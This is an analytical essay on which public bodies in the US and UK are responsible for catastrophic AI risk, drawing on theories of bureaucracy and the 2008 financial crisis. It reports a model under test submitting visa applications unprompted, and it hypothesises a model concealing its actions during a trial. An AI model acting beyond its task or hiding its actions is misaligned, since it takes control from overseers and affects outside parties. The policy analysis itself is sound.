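# Who in government is responsible for catastrophic AI risk

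## What it means for a government to own a risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or lasting damage to society, through misuse, loss of control or the failure of critical systems. Since 2023 several governments have set up offices to study it, and by the end of 2026 ministers, intelligence chiefs, prosecutors and parliamentary committees had all taken some part in the work. Nuclear reactors and airliners each have a public body that must keep them safe and can take them out of service. In late 2026, people in Washington and London openly disagreed about whether advanced AI has such a body, and whether it should.

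A fairly harmless incident brought the dispute over responsibility into view. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, told the State Department that one of its models under test had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through the department's public web form. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that officials had processed none of them and that the model had not broken into any of the department's systems. The State Department ran the form, and the Commerce Department had a unit for testing new models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and became CAISSI in autumn 2026. But the public reply came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that President Trump had announced five days earlier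 ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). Its leaders told all AI companies that reporting such incidents was "not optional", but did not mention any penalty for failing to report them.

When Trump announced the force, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that nobody knew what authority its head would have or whether he would review the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. A month later, the Justice Department announced its own AI task force.

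Britain had the same problem with different offices. Its AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) examines frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, before their release. This pre-deployment testing depends on the developers' consent. Ministers have otherwise left AI to existing sector regulators, such as those for medicine, finance and media, each within its own field. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that these regulators could neither test an AI system before its release nor block the release of one that posed unacceptable risks, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

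### The routes to catastrophe

Part of the confusion comes from the risk itself, which is several risks with different histories.

A capable model can help an attacker find and exploit weaknesses in the networks that run power stations, hospitals or banks. It can also give someone with little training expert knowledge of chemistry or biology, making it possible for them to build a chemical or biological weapon. Armed forces can use AI systems for targeting or early warning, where a mistake may start an exchange of fire before commanders can stop it. Another risk is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily stop.

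Governments had offices for hackers, pathogens and weapons long before they had offices for AI. Cyberattacks fall to cyber and intelligence agencies, biological weapons to health and defence departments, and military use to the defence ministry, which also buys the technology. Loss of control over AI does not clearly belong to any existing department. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a summit in Britain in November 2023, did recognise it as a risk. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes the declaration's passage on frontier AI, which names both intentional misuse and unintended issues of control, with special concern for cybersecurity and biotechnology. The passage does not mention military use.

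The US Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force shows how a mandate can cover the older risk of people misusing technology but miss the newer one of AI models acting without being asked. *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, describes a founding memorandum directed at misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. A model that fills in visa forms without being asked fits this mandate poorly, unless prosecutors treat its developer as the offender.

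Loss of control also differs from the other routes because the body with the power to intervene may find that the power no longer works. A private member's bill that Alex Sobel MP brought to the British Parliament in September 2026 would ban "artificial superintelligence". According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines this as AI able to damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". An owner of this route therefore has to act early, while its powers still work, even though the evidence will look weak.

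### Five things that "responsible" can mean

People use the word "responsible" for five things, and a public body can have any of them without the rest. In a town with an old bridge, the clerk who must keep the list of bridges has a mandate, which is a task that a law, an order or a ministerial decision gives to a public body. The police officer who closes the road has authority, the legal power to make others act. The roads office has a budget for repairs. The engineer who can tell a harmless crack from a bad one has expertise. The mayor who must explain a collapse to a public inquiry, and may lose office over it, has accountability. Even with all five in place, the bridge can fall if the clerk records that it sways but her note never reaches the engineer.

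A risk owner is a named body that must monitor one risk, can get the information it needs, has the authority and resources to act on that information, and is accountable for failure. A mandate gap is a part of a risk that no public body has the task or the power to handle.

New AI bodies tend to start with little more than a mandate. The Super Intelligence Force is a coordinating body, meaning a council, task force or office that aligns other agencies but usually cannot command them. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter is to review AI risks and the existing channels for reporting incidents, and to recommend improvements "under existing authorities". Its four leaders all have other jobs, running the intelligence community, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering arm and the federal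 personnel office. None of these organisations has the safety of AI models as its core mission, the task that its staff, budget and reputation serve.

### A regulator and a safety institute

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a fair example of clear ownership. No company may run a commercial power reactor in the United States without its licence. Its own inspectors work at every operating plant, so it does not depend on the owner's account of events. Industry fees pay for most of its work. It can also shut a plant down, as it did in March 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. The reactors stayed off until 1989. The president nominates its commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and they answer to Congress. Many people think the commission is too slow, and others think it is too close to the industry, but both groups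 know which agency to complain to.

A government can own a risk without licensing each new product. In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* compared AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. Carmakers do not need the agency's licence to sell a new model, but it can order them to recall a defective one.

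An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without the power to regulate. Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes of 2023 and 2024 were all technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory power. Their main work was evaluation, which uses a set of tasks to show what a model can do, such as whether it helps with a cyberattack or gives expert-level help in biology. They also did research, worked on standards and cooperated with one another. The European Union's AI Office, from the same period, does similar testing but is also a regulator.

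Araujo and colleagues saw the institutes' lack of power as partly an advantage, because a small body of experts that cannot levy fines avoids heavy procedure and political fights, and can hire researchers who would not join a ministry. They also thought that government status helped the institutes negotiate access to models, because companies that refused might face stronger enforcement. This depends on the threat being credible. A company has less to fear from refusing when the government has publicly ruled out new regulation, as Trump's had by autumn 2026.

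### The five questions

The same five questions can test any government's arrangements for AI:

1. Who must watch the risk?
2. Who has a right to the facts?
3. Who may stop or change a model?
4. Who has the staff and the money?
5. Who answers for failure?

The answer to the question about watching is "yes" only if a named body has a lasting duty to watch a named risk. The Super Intelligence Force was doing a study, with 120 days from October 2026 to report, and somebody would have to keep watching after it ended.

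A government needs a right to the facts because a developer knows more about its models and their behaviour than the officials who oversee it. The visa applications dated from May and August, but Anthropic found them in late September and told the State Department in October. A government therefore needs a rule about what companies must tell it and by when. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, wrote to Britain's AI minister in September 2026 to ask what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether he thought them adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). A government that has access to models only by invitation can also lose it for reasons unrelated to safety. The Indian Express, in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, noted reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new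 models from the British testers until an American review was complete. The minister said that the testers did have access to the latest models, but conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be clear-eyed about how permanent that access was.

The usefulness of a power to stop a model depends largely on when that power begins. Many proposals start it at release, but a veto over release would not have covered the model that filled in visa forms, which was still being tested. Nobody can reliably recall a model once its files are public and people have copied them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, addresses both problems. Its list of gaps in British law includes controls on training and internal use, as well as safeguards for releases that no one can reverse. The MPs want a regulator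 that could pause high-risk training, delay or forbid deployment and suspend a running service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

The Associated Press reported that CAISI was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent leader in November 2026. More money would not be enough, because some of the expertise the agency needs does not exist yet. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies AI testing, told the agency that there was no standard way to check how safely AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) behave in the real world. Testers who look only at the result, such as a correctly booked flight, can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

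Governments leave the question about failure unanswered more often than the others. American officials have placed much of the burden on the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, under a voluntary accord of September 2026, six of them agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to aim for a board committee review of their compliance by 31 January 2027. Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) reports that Scott Kupor, one of the force's leaders, argues that such audits and reports to boards carry consequences under securities law that rival those of government oversight. He may be right about the pressure on directors, but securities law protects investors, and most victims of a catastrophe would not be shareholders. The British committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society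 should accept.

### Partial gaps, and several owners

Answering "no" to one of these five questions is a much smaller problem than answering "no" to all of them. If a body has a mandate, good staff and the ability to examine the models, but no power to intervene, one act of the legislature can fix that, and the body's own staff can explain to legislators why it is needed. If every answer is "no", there is no such body or staff to point out the gap, and it may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. A minister who is held responsible for failures but has neither the information nor the power to prevent them is a scapegoat. An official who has power but no duty to explain its use may be worse. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice warned in the Associated Press article that treating model safety as a national security matter invites executive discretion and secrecy.

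It is also not obvious that one owner is best. Kupor told Curi that AI regulation might end up divided among federal agencies, and there is a case for that. Experts on pathogens are rarely experts on networks, and a second agency may catch problems that the first missed or preferred to ignore. Araujo and colleagues took a middle position, arguing that AI policy as a whole suits a group of agencies, but that the risks of the most advanced models change so fast that they merit a dedicated body.

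The case against dividing a task among many bodies is that none can be held to account for the whole, a problem known as diffuse responsibility. There was some evidence of this in Washington in 2026. Curi described one camp, around the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff, that favoured some oversight of new models, and another, including the Pentagon's Emil Michael, that feared any slowdown. Michael was also one of the force's four leaders. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, after what a White House official called coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

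How the work is divided probably matters more than how many bodies share it. Having several owners can work if each agency has the facts, powers and money to deal with one whole route to catastrophe, and if someone is also responsible for the risks that fit no route. Loss of control is the most likely of these. Dividing the work by function, so that one body has the facts and another has the powers, is riskier because warnings have to pass between them. The British MPs nonetheless chose this kind of division. AISI would supply the evidence, ministers would set the limits and a separate regulator would enforce them, all under a statute that does not yet exist.

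## What theories of bureaucracy predict

When no law assigns a new danger to anyone, the heads of existing agencies decide whether to take it on. Political scientists and economists have disagreed since the 1960s about what they will decide. Their evidence comes from police forces, post offices, farm departments and ministries. Most of it is decades older than modern AI, which is an advantage because nobody tailored the theories to fit the AI cases.

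### Autonomy or money

James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that the people who run agencies want autonomy more than growth. By autonomy he meant freedom to run their own affairs, with few rivals and few outsiders giving orders. An agency that does one job for a long time recruits people who believe in that job, and they work well without much supervision. A very different task disturbs this because it needs other kinds of experts, who want their own path to promotion. It also attracts new critics and takes up the director's time. A sensible director may therefore refuse the task even if money comes with it.

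Wilson's best-known example is J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for decades and kept it out of drug enforcement because he feared drug money would corrupt his agents. The bureau took on drug cases only in 1982, a decade after Hoover's death, when the attorney general gave it jurisdiction. Army leaders likewise accepted a separate air force in 1947 because they did not want airmen to swamp the rest of the army.

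Based on his findings, Wilson advised agency directors to look for tasks that nobody else performs, fight anyone who tries to take theirs, avoid work far from their core mission, and be wary of joint ventures. Two of these rules conflict when the task is preventing loss of control over AI. Hardly anybody else performs this task, which is a reason to claim it, but it is also far from what any established agency does. Wilson's examples suggest that distance from the core mission usually matters more.

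He also noticed that some agencies can observe their own work but not its results. Officers in a peacetime army can watch every drill without learning whether they would win a war, so they manage by rules and inspections. An office that guards against an unprecedented catastrophe would have the same problem. Its director could report how many models it had tested but not how many disasters it had prevented, and so would have little evidence to justify its budget.

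Executives in Wilson's account guard their turf and autonomy but also struggle to secure resources, according to The Regulatory Review's summary. William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the Pentagon, made budgets central in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the first formal theory of how government bureaus supply their services. He assumed that the head of a bureau serves his own interests and wants the largest budget he can get. Economists at the time commonly assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures, according to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013).

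In Niskanen's model, a legislature pays a bureau a lump sum for a year's output. The legislature knows what the output is worth to it, but only the bureau knows what the output costs. Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* explains that the bureau finds the largest output whose cost is just below its value to the legislature, then exaggerates the cost of every smaller output so that none looks like a better deal.

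Suppose a legislature values the first safety inspection of the year at £99,000 and each further one at £2,000 less than the one before, while every inspection costs £60,000. It should buy 20, since the 21st is worth only £59,000. Those 20 are worth £1.6 million and cost £1.2 million, which leaves the public £400,000 better off. A bureau that can hide its costs will sell 40 instead. Those 40 are worth £2.4 million and cost the same amount, so the public gains nothing and the bureau has twice the budget.

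A new risk is attractive to a bureau that wants a larger budget, because the legislature will provide more money to address it. The theory therefore predicts that several agencies will compete for responsibility for catastrophic AI risk. Critics doubted that officials care so much about the total budget, and Niskanen later agreed that they care mainly about the discretionary budget, the money left after the bureau has covered the minimum cost of its work. Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials prefer small, prestigious units close to ministers to large departments full of routine work. If he is right, ambitious officials would rather advise ministers on AI than inspect data centres.

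Wilson's and Niskanen's theories make the same predictions about much of AI risk. Both would expect a cyber agency to claim funded work on AI-assisted hacking, and neither would expect a health department to volunteer for unfunded work on loss of control over AI models. They disagree about funded tasks that are far from an agency's core mission, which Niskanen would expect its director to accept and Wilson would expect the director to decline. If no agency wanted a well-funded programme on loss of control, that would be strong evidence against Niskanen's theory.

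### How departments block one another

Even a department that wants to act usually has to consult the others. Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf studied this in the German federal government in the 1970s and called what they found negative coordination. One department drafts a proposal and every other department checks it for harm to its own interests, but nobody has the job of checking whether it would solve the problem. The cabinet is generally unwilling to act while departments still disagree, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Experienced drafters therefore remove anything likely to draw an objection before they circulate the draft.

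Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, give a simple formula for how quickly agreement becomes unlikely as more departments must agree. If the interests of n departments are unrelated and possible proposals are scattered at random, a proposal that suits one department has a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being acceptable to all the others. That chance is 50% with two departments, about 6% with five, and about 0.2% with ten. Real departments share a government and some goals, so their odds are better than this, but each extra veto still narrows the range of possible agreements.

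An advantage of negative coordination is that no change it allows makes any participant worse off. Charles Lindblom, the American theorist whose work Scharpf and Mohr were testing, also hoped that vetoes would push people to invent solutions acceptable to everyone. The advantage is lost when outside events make the existing position worse. Scharpf and Mohr note in a footnote that a pure system of vetoes then prevents adjustment for as long as anyone still prefers to keep the old decision. This problem applies directly to AI, because models grow more capable whether or not departments agree, while a ministry that promotes the industry may be content with rules written for weaker models.

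The alternative is positive coordination, in which departments share what they know and look together for the best overall answer. Mayntz and Scharpf saw it in task forces whose members had to invent joint policies while protecting their home departments. Those two jobs conflict, and the difficulty grows with the number of members. Finding a better solution requires members to speak openly about costs and aims, but tougher negotiators can exploit those who do.

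Scharpf and Mohr's computer simulation suggests a workable compromise, in which a small coalition devises a policy, then gets outsiders' consent and compensates those who would lose. This achieved fairly large gains in the simulation without endless negotiation. Scharpf (1993) argued in *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen* that negotiation works better inside a hierarchy or an established network. On this account, a coordinating body for AI would do best with a few members and a leader above them who is prepared to impose a decision.

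All this assumes that somebody has raised the problem. *The Blind Spots of Public Bureaucracy and the Politics of Non-Coordination*, a 2019 volume edited by Tobias Bach and Kai Wegrich, is about problems that nobody raises. In the opening chapter, *Blind Spots, Biased Attention, and the Politics of Non-coordination*, Bach and Wegrich trace such failures to organisations whose members are trying to behave rationally, so they can occur even when staff are neither lazy nor stupid.

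In the magazine Risk & Regulation, the editors and Martin Lodge described four biases in bureaucracies. Selective perception comes from specialisation, since officials earn rewards for results in their own area even when these cause problems in other areas. Bureaucratic politics is fighting over turf, which includes denying responsibility for unpopular tasks. A blind spot is a problem that staff do not know they are missing, because their professional training shapes what they see as a problem. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, regulators relied on banks to manage their own risks. An Achilles' heel is a weakness built into an organisation's structure, such as a steep hierarchy that distorts information on its way up.

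The three researchers use the word "underlap" for a problem that no organisation wants to take on, and they report that it is much more common than overlap. This is plausible but hard to verify, because agencies that fight over a task leave letters and lawsuits behind, while a task that nobody claimed leaves almost no record. They also acknowledge that remedies such as impact assessments and challenge panels can widen an agency's view, but that officials learn to complete the procedure without changing their minds.

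The remedy for a department's neglect of AI risk depends on whether it has a turf problem or a blind spot. A department that understands loss of control but avoids working on it needs an order or a budget. If its staff think of technology only as a tool in human hands, it may need different staff, because those ordered to work on loss of control would probably look for criminals using AI and, finding none, report no threat.

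### Blame

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than winning credit because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, pass responsibility to others, find scapegoats or join whichever side is winning. They even give up powers that could bring them credit. For example, if pensions rise automatically, politicians no longer set them and cannot be blamed for their size.

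Ministers get little credit for preventing a catastrophe. If a minister blocks a dangerous model, its developer will complain the same day, but she will never meet the people whose lives she may have saved. If something goes wrong after she has accepted responsibility for the risk, she will be the obvious person to blame, whereas otherwise she can share the blame with the rest of the government. She therefore has good reason, before any disaster, to commission a study and avoid taking on the power to act.

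This changes once the public expects somebody to act. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, before trouble comes, from reactive blame avoidance, after it. Officials who anticipate blame have reason to keep their distance from the risk, while those reacting to trouble have reason to respond visibly, for example with a new task force, an inquiry or a stern letter to a company. Such activity does not always amount to ownership, since an official can react energetically for a month without acquiring any lasting duty.

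*The Blame Game* (Hood, 2011) sorts the ways officials avoid blame into three groups. Presentational strategies affect how events are presented to the public, for example by changing the subject or keeping a low profile. Agency strategies concern who holds the task, mainly whether officials direct the work or delegate it. Policy strategies change the work itself, as when officials follow a fixed procedure so that nobody can criticise their judgement, or stop offering a service that might go wrong.

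Hood thinks that the fear of blame can help to pin down responsibility. A minister who hands a dangerous task to an independent regulator may only want to protect herself, but the task then belongs to a named body with a chief executive and a statute. Blame avoidance could therefore unintentionally make a specific body responsible for AI risk, provided that the minister also gives it the powers to manage that risk.

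A government may also fail without any single person doing anything very wrong, which Thompson (1980) called the problem of many hands. For example, a developer might tell a government testing office that a model concealed its actions during a trial. The tester writes a careful but dull report, an official in a coordinating committee files it, and the minister's adviser leaves it out of a briefing because it is long and technical. If the model does serious damage six months later, it is hard to say who is responsible.

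Thompson, an American political philosopher, rejected the two usual ways of assigning responsibility. Hierarchical responsibility blames the minister, even one who never saw the report, while collective responsibility blames everyone, which in practice often means nobody. He preferred to ask whether each official's conduct contributed to the outcome and whether she acted knowingly and freely. Excuses can then be examined one at a time. For example, an adviser's excuse that she did not know the report was important fails if it was her job to know. In later work on the design of organisations, Thompson considered the people who set up these reporting chains, such as whoever chose to route the warning through a committee with no power.

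The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody involved is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The lost report is mostly a case of fragmented responsibility. An inquiry could fault the tester for her wording and the adviser for her omission, and still find that nobody had to make sure a warning led to action.

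### The volunteer's dilemma

In "Volunteer's Dilemma" (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann offered a way to quantify the hope that somebody else will act. In his game, one volunteer is enough to help everybody, but only volunteers bear the burden. Suppose N agencies all learn of a danger. If at least one acts, every agency gains B. Any agency that acts loses C, which is smaller than B. If no agency acts, none gains anything.

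Suppose every agency gains B if at least one of them addresses the danger, and any agency that acts loses C, which is less than B. Each would rather act than see the danger ignored, but would prefer that another agency do it. If the N agencies are identical and cannot talk, the natural solution is for each to act with the same probability. Let q be the probability that an agency stays out. An agency that acts gets B − C. An agency that stays out gets B unless the other N − 1 all stay out too, so it can expect B × (1 − q^(N−1)). In equilibrium these two amounts must be equal, because otherwise every agency would switch to the better choice. Setting them equal gives q = (C/B)^(1/(N−1)), so the probability that all N stay out is q^N, or (C/B)^(N/(N−1)).

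| Number of agencies | Chance that each one acts, if C/B = 0.2 | Chance that nobody acts, if C/B = 0.2 | Chance that nobody acts, if C/B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 25% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 42% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 46% |

When C/B is 0.2, the danger is about four times as likely to go unattended with ten agencies as with two, although any one of the ten could deal with it. The probability keeps rising as more agencies join, but it never exceeds C/B, or 20%. Once there are several agencies, the cost of acting therefore matters more than their number.

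B is the agency's own gain, which may be tiny compared with the country's. An agency that uses its budget, political credit and best staff on loss of control bears the whole of C, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never hear of its work. If C exceeds B, no agency acts, however many there are. If the task comes with a generous budget, C may drop below zero, and then every agency volunteers. The same calculation covers both Wilson and Niskanen, who disagree mainly about whether agency heads lose more than they gain from a new task.

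The formula makes the strong assumptions that the agencies are identical, choose once and at the same moment, know the costs and benefits, and cannot make a deal, and that one volunteer is always enough. Real officials telephone each other, meet again next month and differ in what they can do, so one of them often looks like the obvious volunteer. "An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma" (Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith, 2017) tested groups of different sizes and found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the formula predicts. But the chance of having no volunteer fell as groups grew, which contradicts the formula. The table is best read as an illustration of why more agencies need not mean more safety.

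The calculation assumes that every agency is in the same position, which is no longer true once a president or a statute assigns the task to one of them. The named agency knows that the others will stay out, so it can no longer hope that one of them will act. Assignment can also bring a budget, which reduces C, and a threat of punishment for inaction, worth F. The agency then acts whenever B + F is greater than C, even if it would never have volunteered.

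Assigning the task to a weak office can be worse than assigning it to nobody. If a small office without legal powers gets the task and deals with the danger only 60% of the time, and the nine other agencies consider the matter closed, the chance of failure is 40%. It was 17% when nobody was in charge and ten capable agencies each decided whether to act. The comparison favors the ten agencies because it assumes that any of them would have succeeded by acting, but it still shows why the announcement of a new AI office is not good news in itself.

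### The case for overlap

Reformers usually respond to such problems by removing duplication. Martin Landau, an American political scientist, criticized this habit in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969). He observed that engineers put backup systems in aircraft because every part eventually fails, while administrators try to build governments without backups. He saw the American constitution, with its two legislative chambers and separate courts, as a redundant system that had worked rather well.

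Landau's calculation assumes that agencies fail independently. If one agency misses a dangerous model 30% of the time, two that work separately will both miss it 9% of the time, and three will all miss it 2.7% of the time. Three mediocre agencies are therefore better than one very good agency that misses 5%. When a single miss could be catastrophic, this is a strong argument against making one agency solely responsible.

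This calculation assumes that the agencies fail separately. Suppose instead that all three rely on the developer's own test results, and that for one dangerous model in ten, those results hide the problem from all of them. Each agency still misses 30% of dangerous models overall, but all three now miss the same one about 11% of the time, roughly four times as often as if they failed separately. Adding more agencies that rely on the same results could not bring this below 10%. Duplicate agencies without their own access to the facts would therefore provide much less protection than their number suggests.

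Officials may work less hard when another agency has the same task, whereas Landau treated agencies rather like a car's brakes, which work the same with or without a second set. "A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy" (Michael Ting, 2003) models this problem mathematically, with a political leader deciding how many agencies should be given a task. Redundancy helps when the agencies do not share the leader's aims, because the leader has several chances to get some effort out of reluctant staff. It is less useful when even one agency wants roughly what the leader wants. That agency would have worked hard alone but may leave the work to the others, and the agencies together can achieve less than that one would have alone.

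For AI, this suggests that a government whose departments are all indifferent to loss of control could sensibly make two of them responsible for it. If the government has one institute whose staff joined because they worry about this risk, it should probably give that institute full responsibility and be careful about adding a second. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, similarly warned in "The Problem of Redundancy Problem" (2004) that additional guards can create new ways for things to go wrong, and that people may take more risks because they trust the extra protection.

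Niskanen also wanted several bureaus to compete to provide the same service, but his reason was that a legislature is harder to fool when it can compare their budgets. A second AI testing centre could help the legislature in this way even if it never found a dangerous model that the first had missed.

### Agencies that take on more

The theories of avoidance have trouble explaining how governments come to do new things. Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) addresses this with a history of three American departments between 1862 and 1928. He found that officials in the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture built new missions for themselves, sometimes well before Congress wanted them.

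Officials began with experiments small enough to avoid opposition. The Post Office tried free mail delivery to farms in 1896, when most country people still had to collect their letters in town. Through the trials, officials gained practical knowledge that politicians lacked and won support from farmers, newspapers and businesses that otherwise agreed on little. By the time Congress made the service permanent in 1902, refusing would have been difficult. Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, took a similar approach to adulterated food. He published tests, allied himself with women's clubs and state chemists, and helped bring about the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which his own bureau then enforced.

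Carpenter concludes that agencies gain autonomy through a reputation for doing something that nobody else can do, supported by networks that no single politician controls. This is encouraging for AI safety institutes, which have rare skills and can publish impressive results. But building such a reputation can take decades. Wiley joined the Department of Agriculture in 1883 and needed 23 years to win the 1906 food and drug law, even though voters could notice bad food themselves. Agencies also often fail to gain autonomy this way, as the Department of the Interior, the third department Carpenter studied, did. An institute whose director changes every year, or whose staff leave for the companies it tests, would struggle even to start.

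Congress regularly gives related powers to different agencies and seldom resolves the overlap afterwards. In "Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space" (2012), law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi recommend that agencies keep their separate powers and use better tools for working together. A law can require one agency to consult another and to answer its objections in public. Agencies can sign agreements about who does what, or write a single rule jointly, and the White House can supervise the process.

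The 2010 joint rule on cars is an example of successful coordination between agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency had power over greenhouse gas emissions and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had power over fuel economy, so carmakers faced two sets of demands on the same engines. Under pressure from the president, the agencies had their experts work together and issued matching standards.

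Both agencies in that story already had legal authority, a staff of engineers and a reason to fear being left out, and coordination let them combine their powers. Officials who have only the right to be consulted have no such powers to combine, so an agreement between five of their offices may produce little more than a list of contacts. Freeman and Rossi's advice is therefore likely to help more with AI-assisted cyberattacks, where several agencies have real powers, than with loss of control.

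### Six predictions

The theories conflict, so no government's record could confirm all of them. Each prediction below comes with the evidence that would count against it.

1. **Agencies will claim the parts of AI risk that bring money and resemble their existing work, such as cyber defence, and will leave loss of control unclaimed.** An established agency that asked for a permanent duty over loss of control, before any order or major incident pushed it to do so, would refute this. A well-funded loss-of-control programme that several agencies fought over would support Niskanen against Wilson.

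2. **Where existing departments can veto the plan, a new AI body will get a mandate to study, test or advise, and will not get the power to stop a model.** Scharpf's account would be wrong about any government that granted such a power over the sustained objection of a major department, without a crisis to force the decision.

3. **Loss of control will get a lasting owner only where a president, a minister or a statute names one and pays for it.** Agencies could disprove this by dividing the work among themselves and keeping to the arrangement for several years. The prediction would also fail if a named body with enough money and power still left the task undone.

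4. **After a serious incident, leaders will reorganise offices and put pressure on companies sooner than they accept new duties for themselves.** This follows from Weaver and Hood. It fails if, within a year, a government responds with a law that gives a named public body both new powers and the duty to answer for their use.

5. **A second body will catch dangers that the first missed only if it has its own access to the facts.** Landau's insurance would be more robust than this if agencies that all depended on the same developer's reports regularly corrected one another's mistakes.

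6. **A technical institute that keeps its experts and builds a wide circle of supporters will gain tasks and powers beyond its original mandate.** Carpenter's history allows this process a decade or more, so a slow start proves little. But if politicians cut the remit of an institute that had a strong reputation and broad support, and paid no price for it, that would be evidence against him.

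## Systemic financial risk before and after the 2008 crisis

Systemic financial risk is the danger that trouble at one firm or in one market spreads until the financial system can no longer lend, make payments or insure. Finance is a useful test of the theories because the outcome is known. Before 2008, Britain and the United States each had regulators for individual firms but nobody in charge of the whole system. After the crisis, the United States set up a council of regulators to oversee it, while Britain gave the job to one committee inside its central bank.

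### Three authorities and a bank run

Under the British system of the late 1990s, the Treasury was responsible for legislation, the Bank of England had general responsibility for financial stability, and the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised firms. In September 2007 savers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets. It was the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times.

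The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* of January 2008 blamed Northern Rock's directors first, for a reckless business model. It also concluded that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty to ensure that the bank would not endanger the financial system. The three authorities had no clear leader, and their deputies had not planned how to announce the deposit guarantee that eventually stopped the run.

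According to UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the three bodies tested their response to a failing bank in 2004 and found gaps in the law. In January 2008 the committee was still asking for a legal regime to deal with failing banks.

A larger problem was that nobody was adding up the risks across firms. In *The Turner Review* (March 2009), the FSA admitted that it had concentrated on individual institutions, checked their procedures more than their strategies, and trusted managers to judge their own risks. The Bank of England had been concentrating on inflation. Both bodies claimed that they had no legal obligation to analyse systemic risk (CMS Law-Now, *The revolution in bank regulation*, 2009). Lord Turner, the FSA's chairman, thought that each had been "so keen to concentrate on their own specific responsibility" that they left an "under lap" between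 them (Bank of England, *Crisis and crash lessons for regulation*). This fits Wilson's account of agencies sticking to their core missions.

### AIG and the savings-bank regulator

American International Group (AIG) was an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets. One of its units, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller takes a fee and promises to cover the buyer's losses if a loan or bond defaults. By December 2005 the unit had $80 billion of these obligations and commitments. Many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash as security if the insured assets lost value or AIG's own credit rating fell. AIG could therefore run out of cash well before it owed much on defaults.

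The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that federal deregulation barred state insurance regulators from overseeing credit default swaps, which resemble insurance, according to Insurance Journal (2011). That left oversight to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings banks, which supervised AIG's parent holding company because AIG had opened a savings bank in 2000. The savings bank was about a thousandth the size of the group.

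OTS officials later played down their responsibility for the rest. Michael Finn, a regional director, told a congressional panel in *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010) that the law let the agency regulate holding companies mainly to protect their savings banks. He said the agency had never had authority over systemic risk, and he supported creating a regulator with that authority.

This defence did not convince the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Its chapter on the AIG rescue, *September 2008*, notes that OTS examiners had inspected Financial Products, which undercut the claim that they had no authority there. The agency had also lobbied the European Union to recognise it as AIG's overall supervisor, because European rules required foreign groups to have one. Yet its former director, John Reich, told the commission that he did not understand the duties this status carried, and Finn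 maintained that it brought no new powers. Niskanen's theory helps explain why an agency would lobby for a bigger role, and Wilson's helps explain why it would then neglect the unfamiliar work, but neither theory fully predicts both behaviours.

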